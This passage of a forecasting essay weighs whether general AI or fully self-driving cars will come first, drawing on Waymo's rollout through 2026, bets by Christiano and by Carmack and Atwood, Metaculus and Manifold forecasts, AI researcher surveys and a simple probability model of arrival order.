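Companies such as Waymo already sell driverless rides to the public. If that counts as "commercialized", the event Yudkowsky thought might never happen has happened. His guess is still open if the word means that an ordinary person can buy a car that drives itself anywhere. Alexander's essay uses this narrower meaning, as did Yudkowsky when a reader suggested a bet about Level 5 cars. Yudkowsky replied that once people could buy such a car, Christiano would have confidently predicted something on which he himself had no firm view. He could then infer very little from his model about how much time was left.

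Even on the broader reading, the evidence against Yudkowsky is modest because his guess was so weak. If he gave a 55% chance that catastrophe would come before commercial robotaxis, and a sceptic gave 5%, then they gave robotaxis a 45% and a 95% chance of arriving first. The arrival of robotaxis therefore favours the sceptic by about two to one. If "would not be the least bit surprised" meant 20%, the ratio is only 1.2 to one.

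Robotaxis are stronger evidence against the reason he gave, because regulators have allowed driverless cars on the road without waiting for general AI. California suspended Cruise but let Waymo expand. Driving also followed the path Christiano described, from weak prototypes through decades of investment to a growing business.

His prediction about the economy requires much more than this. At its latest quarterly rate, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo takes in about $1.5 billion a year. That is less than 0.002% of world output, which was already about $86 trillion in 2018. Yudkowsky had said he ruled out a long period in which powerful AI visibly raised growth, but had fewer doubts about individual technologies working. A robotaxi business of this size is consistent with both views about growth.

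### Whether general AI would quickly solve driving

Kokotajlo's indirect route and Yudkowsky's remark both depend on a general AI being able to produce good driving software. A system better than the best engineers could plausibly do this. It could search recordings for rare cases, build better simulators and train a smaller network to fit the car's computer. But cars' computers might be too weak to run the software they need, in which case people would have to replace millions of them by hand.

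Building the cars would take longer than writing the software. A million rides a day would require about 42,000 cars, roughly ten times Waymo's fleet in the autumn of 2026. A program can design a factory and order parts, but people or robots still have to build the cars. The wait would be much shorter if the new software could run on cars that people already own, such as Teslas with the AI4 computer, because 42,000 willing owners would be enough.

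Testing adds a delay that depends on what the developer has to prove. At Waymo's pace in mid-2026, a new system would need about a week to drive the 3.9 million miles required to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, but 15 months to drive the 250 million required for deaths. A fleet of 42,000 cars could drive 250 million miles in about six weeks, but regulators are unlikely to allow so many cars on the road before the test is over. Simulation results could shorten the process if regulators trusted them, but regulators might have less reason to trust a system that an AI had designed and no person fully understood.

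Permits would add more time in places like California. A general AI could prepare the applications in an afternoon, but it could not make the hearings happen sooner.

If general AI arrived while robotaxi fleets were still small, it could therefore solve the software problem within weeks, and robotaxis could still take a year or more to reach a million daily rides. If it arrived when Waymo and its rivals were already close to a million, it would make little difference to when they got there. It would help more with Level 5, where software is the main obstacle.

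## Bets, surveys and forecasts about the order

How much general AI could speed up the rollout of robotaxis depends on how large the fleets are when general AI arrives. Several people have bet money on when these technologies will arrive, and thousands have entered forecasts on public websites or answered surveys. Almost all of them predicted dates for one technology at a time, so readers have to infer the order.

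### Christiano's lost bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets, since almost everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, at 50% to 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. In July 2023, only Phoenix clearly met the terms. Waymo and Cruise also gave rides in San Francisco, but passengers had to get through a waiting list, and many Cruise passengers could ride only at night.

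A dozen bets on one event amount to a single test, so the loss is weaker evidence than it sounds. Christiano's 60% forecast implied a 40% chance of the actual outcome, while a sceptic's 10% would have implied 90%, so the result favours the sceptic by 2.25 to one. Christiano thinks he should have said 30% to 40%. He considers 10% about as unreasonable as 60%, because the timing depended on events nobody could foresee, such as the pandemic's effect on ride-hailing.

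He rejected the popular claim that experts had been wildly optimistic about self-driving. Most of the people he consulted in 2016 had thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He could find optimism only in company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk's statements.

He did accept that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than test scores suggest, and he expects this to hold throughout machine learning. But he thought it was wrong to conclude from one example that reliability will hold back every use of AI. Driving depends on vigilance more than most tasks do, even for people.

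### Ten large cities

A reader asked Christiano whether he would take the same bet again for July 2028, and he said yes. His median estimate was 2.5 years until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He had first posted two years and raised it within a minute, which he mentioned to show how stable his forecasts were.

His median date was about January 2026. In February, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas. Star 99.7's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* lists the other six as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin.

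The table counts only large cities where anyone could request a ride, so the forecast was less accurate than it looks. Orlando is not one of the 50 largest cities, Waymo carried only invited riders in the four new areas, and Miami did not open to everyone until April.

| Date in 2026 | Large cities open to anyone | Total |
|---|---|---|
| February | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin | 5 |
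| 15 April | Miami | 6 |
| By early July | Nashville | 7 |
| 4 August | Dallas | 8 |
| 20 August | Houston | 9 |
| 14 October | San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa | 12 |

On this count Waymo passed ten cities on 14 October, the date of the last openings listed in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), about nine months after Christiano's median. If invited riders count as members of the public, Nashville became the tenth city in April. People in Atlanta and Austin can request a Waymo only through Uber, but excluding both cities still leaves ten on 14 October. Some of Waymo's metropolitan areas contain more than one large city, so a count by city limits might reach ten a little sooner. By any of these counts the forecast was slightly optimistic, and Christiano would have won a bet at even odds for July 2028.

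Some of his original bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, and for that he gave a median of 3.5 years, or early 2027. This condition is much harder to meet because both ends of a commute must be inside the service area. If the two ends are independent, the area has to contain about 71% of homes and 71% of workplaces to cover half of all commutes (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). Days lost to bad weather raise the requirement further.

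### The Carmack–Atwood bet

John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game *Doom*, has bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, that Level 5 self-driving cars will be commercially available for passenger use in major cities by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, a major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States. Once the passenger gets in and chooses a destination, the car must drive there without human attention, in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. The loser gives $10,000, possibly adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice.

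Atwood bet against Carmack because he thinks everyone underestimates how difficult fully autonomous driving is. By October 2026 anyone could hail a driverless Waymo in six of the ten largest cities, so Carmack would already have won a bet on Level 4. The outcome therefore depends on the words "all conditions", which mean that even a car sold only in Phoenix would have to be able to drive through a Chicago winter. The terms are also unclear about remote assistance, since "zero human attention" could mean the passenger's attention or anybody's.

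### Forecasting sites

Metaculus users have been forecasting driverless cars for over a decade. They gave a 35% chance of yes on *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), and the answer was no. More recently, they have forecast arrival dates for Level 5 driving and general AI separately, so the two can be compared.

Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* had a median of 7 June 2030 for Level 5 in a copy that probably dates from January 2025, with half of the probability between October 2026 and July 2037. By September 2025, the listing beside zavaindar's old question gave 4 August 2029. For general AI, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives dates for both "weakly general AI", which has four narrow conditions, and the "first general AI system", which must also control robots. About 1,700 people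 have made forecasts on the weakly general AI question, written by Anthony (2020), while only 216 had dated Level 5.

| Metaculus median | Weakly general AI | Level 5 | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2027 | June 2030 | July 2032 |
| Autumn 2025 | October 2027 | August 2029 | June 2033 |

Both rows put weakly general AI before Level 5 and the first general AI system after it, so whether general AI comes first depends on which of the two counts as general AI. Kokotajlo's remote-worker definition matches neither, because it requires more than weakly general AI but leaves out robots. A forecast for it could fall before or after Level 5.

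During 2025, the median forecast for Level 5 driving moved 10 months earlier and the median for the first general AI system moved about 11 months later, so the gap grew from two years to almost four. The forecasts shifted towards driving coming first, although a median can move when new forecasters join, even if nobody changes their mind.

The newest Level 5 forecast comes from Manifold, where traders use play money. In March 2026, its market *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* showed the probability passing 50% in the early 2030s. Its conditions are stricter than Metaculus's, since ordinary consumers in both the United States and Europe must be able to get the car for not much more than the price of an expensive car. The market had only 74 traders, so its difference of a few years from Metaculus means little.

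S&P Global Mobility, a firm that forecasts car markets, expected a longer wait. In 2023 it predicted that there would be no privately owned Level 5 cars before 2035, "and probably for some time after that". If S&P and Metaculus users are both right, both kinds of general AI will arrive before privately owned Level 5 cars.

The order can also depend on how widely autonomous driving is available. A question listed beside *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* (isinlorcasens, 2020) asks when various shares of the US population will have access to Level 4 or Level 5 driving. In autumn 2025 the medians were October 2028 for 5%, December 2030 for 10% and May 2034 for 20%. Only the 20% date falls after the June 2033 median for the first general AI system.

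Only 12 people had answered, and the first date they gave already looks too late. Waymo's service areas covered about 1,850 square miles at the end of October 2026. If those areas average 5,000 people per square mile, around 9 million people live in them, or 2.7% of the US population. Waymo could reach 5% if it nearly doubled its territory in two years, which its recent expansion makes plausible.

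### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers have put driving much earlier than general AI. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would be able to do various jobs. The median answer was 2027 for driving a truck and about 2061 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These dates are for feasibility, so a slow replacement of actual drivers would not make the researchers wrong.

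Because driving a truck is a task, a consistent respondent could not predict that machines would do every task before they could drive trucks, so the survey could not have produced Kokotajlo's order. The 34-year gap still shows that researchers considered driving easier than most of what people do.

In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 14 years earlier than the 2016 survey's estimate. They also gave it a 10% chance by 2027, the year the 2016 group had expected machines to be able to drive trucks. But when the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year difference seems to come from the wording. This is twice the gap between truck driving and high-level machine intelligence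 in the 2016 survey, so there is little reason to rely on the exact length of either gap.

### Why two medians do not give the order

Suppose a forecaster's median is 2029 for driving and 2032 for general AI. This does not mean that the forecaster is confident that driving will come first, because both dates are uncertain. If the two dates follow normal distributions with means μ_D and μ_A, standard deviations σ_D and σ_A, and correlation ρ, the probability that general AI arrives first is

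Φ(−(μ_A − μ_D) / √(σ_A² + σ_D² − 2ρσ_Aσ_D))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a standard deviation of four years for driving and five for general AI, the square root equals √(41 − 40ρ).

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | General AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 years | 32% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 years | 26% |
| 0.8 | 3.0 years | 16% |
| 0.95 | 1.7 years | 4% |

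If the dates are independent, general AI has almost a one-in-three chance of coming first, even though its median date is three years later. Positive correlation lowers that chance because shared influences, such as faster chips, better training methods or a fall in investment, shift both dates in the same direction and leave the gap between them roughly the same. Competition for the same chips and engineers would have the opposite effect, and with a correlation of −0.3, the chance rises to 34%.

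The technology with the later median arrival date can still be the more likely to arrive first. Suppose driving has a 51% chance of arriving in 2028 and otherwise arrives in 2045, while general AI has a 49% chance of arriving in 2027 and otherwise arrives in 2032. The medians are 2028 for driving and 2032 for general AI, but if the arrival dates are independent, general AI has a 74% chance of coming first (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.49). Opinions about Level 5 driving may be split this way, with an early date if present methods are sufficient and a much later one if they are not.

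Metaculus's distributions are much wider than those in the table. In autumn 2025, half of the probability for the first general AI system lay between October 2028 and June 2045. A rough calculation from these figures gives about a 36% chance that general AI comes before Level 5 if the dates are independent, and 22% if the logarithms of the waiting times have a correlation of 0.8. It assumes that these logarithms are normally distributed and that the spread for Level 5 had not changed since the start of the year. Metaculus users were therefore far from ruling out Kokotajlo's order, even under the stricter definition of general AI.

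### The delay analogy

Many sceptics reason that self-driving cars arrived years late, so general AI will too. The argument holds only if people expected self-driving much too early and general AI resembles self-driving in whatever caused the delay. Brooks made an early version of the argument in 2019.

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy predicted a "decade of agents" in reply to people in the industry who had promised a year of them. He said an agent would have to do the work of an employee or an intern, and that agents still lacked abilities such as learning continually on the job. He based this estimate on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field turn out right or wrong, not on a model. He thought the problems were difficult but solvable, and a decade felt to him like the average. He says much of his intuition comes from his years working on self-driving at Tesla.

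Karpathy also denied that self-driving had taken only a decade, because he would not consider it finished until people no longer needed a driving licence. He said robotaxi companies still had few cars and lost money on them. He also suspected that they relied on human drivers working out of sight, though he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system. Waymo's later remote-assistance figures do not fit that suspicion, but its losses and limited territory support the rest of his description.

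Patel objected that the limit on the size of a car's neural network and the cost of building each extra car hold back robotaxis but not most office software. Karpathy largely accepted both points but expected some other obstacles, including legal liability, insurance and public resistance, to return in a new form. People have disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for an AI agent.

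In late 2025, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI before 2033 at well under 0.1%, citing the record of self-driving cars as one of several reasons. The contributor noted that Uber, Lyft, Apple, Argo and Cruise had given up on their robotaxi projects or sold them, and that Waymo's 2,000 cars were a negligible share of the 280 million vehicles registered in the United States. Another contributor replied that the use of driverless taxis in California had grown eightfold in a year.

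This sceptic compared Waymo's fleet with all American vehicles, and by that measure it was still negligible after doubling to 4,000. Kokotajlo's million-rides test would take about 42,000 cars, which is only 0.015% of registered vehicles. Robotaxis could therefore pass Kokotajlo's test while the sceptic continued to see no real change in deployment.

The delay in autonomous driving is also far too weak as evidence to support a probability below 0.1%. Someone who starts at 30% and thinks the delay is nine times as likely if general AI is far off as if it is near should end up at about 4.5%. Getting from 30% to 0.1% would take evidence with a ratio of more than 400. Most of that would have to come from the contributor's other arguments, such as the claim that AGI needs new fundamental science.

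How late autonomous driving was depends on whose forecast is used. Musk's promises were off by many years. Christiano gave roughly even odds that driverless cars would reach ten large cities within about seven and a half years, and it took about ten and a half, 1.4 times as long. Company targets still tend to be optimistic. In February 2026 Waymo said it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year, but in September it was providing a little over half that.

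Even if the analogy is sound, it implies a later date for general AI without showing whether driving comes first. Metaculus's median forecasts implied a wait, from late October 2025, of 3.8 years for Level 5 driving and 7.6 years for the first general AI system. Multiplying both waits by 1.4 gives early 2031 and mid-2036, so driving still comes first and the gap widens. If only the driving wait is extended, Level 5 still comes first, in 2031, with general AI in 2033. If general AI arrived on time, driving would have to take more than twice as long as forecast to come second.

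### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have often underestimated progress in language models. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI test scores a year ahead. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was 50%. In the same contest they slightly overestimated progress on robustness, the quality that driving needs most, as measured by how well software recognised images altered to fool it.

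A forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022 had a similar result. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to be able to write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Language models were writing passable essays by the end of 2022, but driverless trucks were still rare in late 2026.

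These examples may overstate the pattern, because people remember surprising successes better than forecasts that came out about right. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a fairer method. In each of five fields, including mathematics and video games, it gives an easier task an 80% chance of success by the end of the year and a harder task a 20% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect one of the easier tasks to fail and one of the harder ones to succeed, so the results can reveal both overestimates and underestimates of progress. Ten forecasts from one year are too few to prove much, but using the same method for driving and language models over several years would make the two records comparable.

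Not all forecasts of general AI have put it too far in the future. In late October 2025, the median on Anthony's question was almost two years away. By June 2026, the date on Metaculus was 23 June 2028, again about two years away, so the expected date had moved back by about as much time as had passed. This may be partly because the question has odd conditions that no company is trying to meet. Driving forecasts can be accurate when they cover only the next few months. On isinlorcasens's question, 62 forecasters expected Waymo to be open to the public in about 4.4 US states at the start of 2026, and the actual number was four.

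The main difference between the two records is probably the kind of milestone people were predicting. The forecasts that underestimated progress were about what a system could do once, in a test, while those that overestimated it were about a service the public could use. In driving, Google's cars had shown by 2010 that Levy and Murnane were too cautious, but Waymo did not open in ten large cities until 2026. Karpathy's complaint about the year of agents suggests that language models have the same gap between a demonstration and a dependable product.

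The record of language models is therefore the better guide to general AI that counts as soon as it works in a laboratory, and it suggests that present forecast dates may be too late. The record of driving is more relevant to AI that employers can trust to replace staff. Under Kokotajlo's two definitions, both records make it more likely that general AI comes first, since they suggest that it will arrive earlier than forecast and robotaxis later, though the most demanding remote jobs limit the effect.
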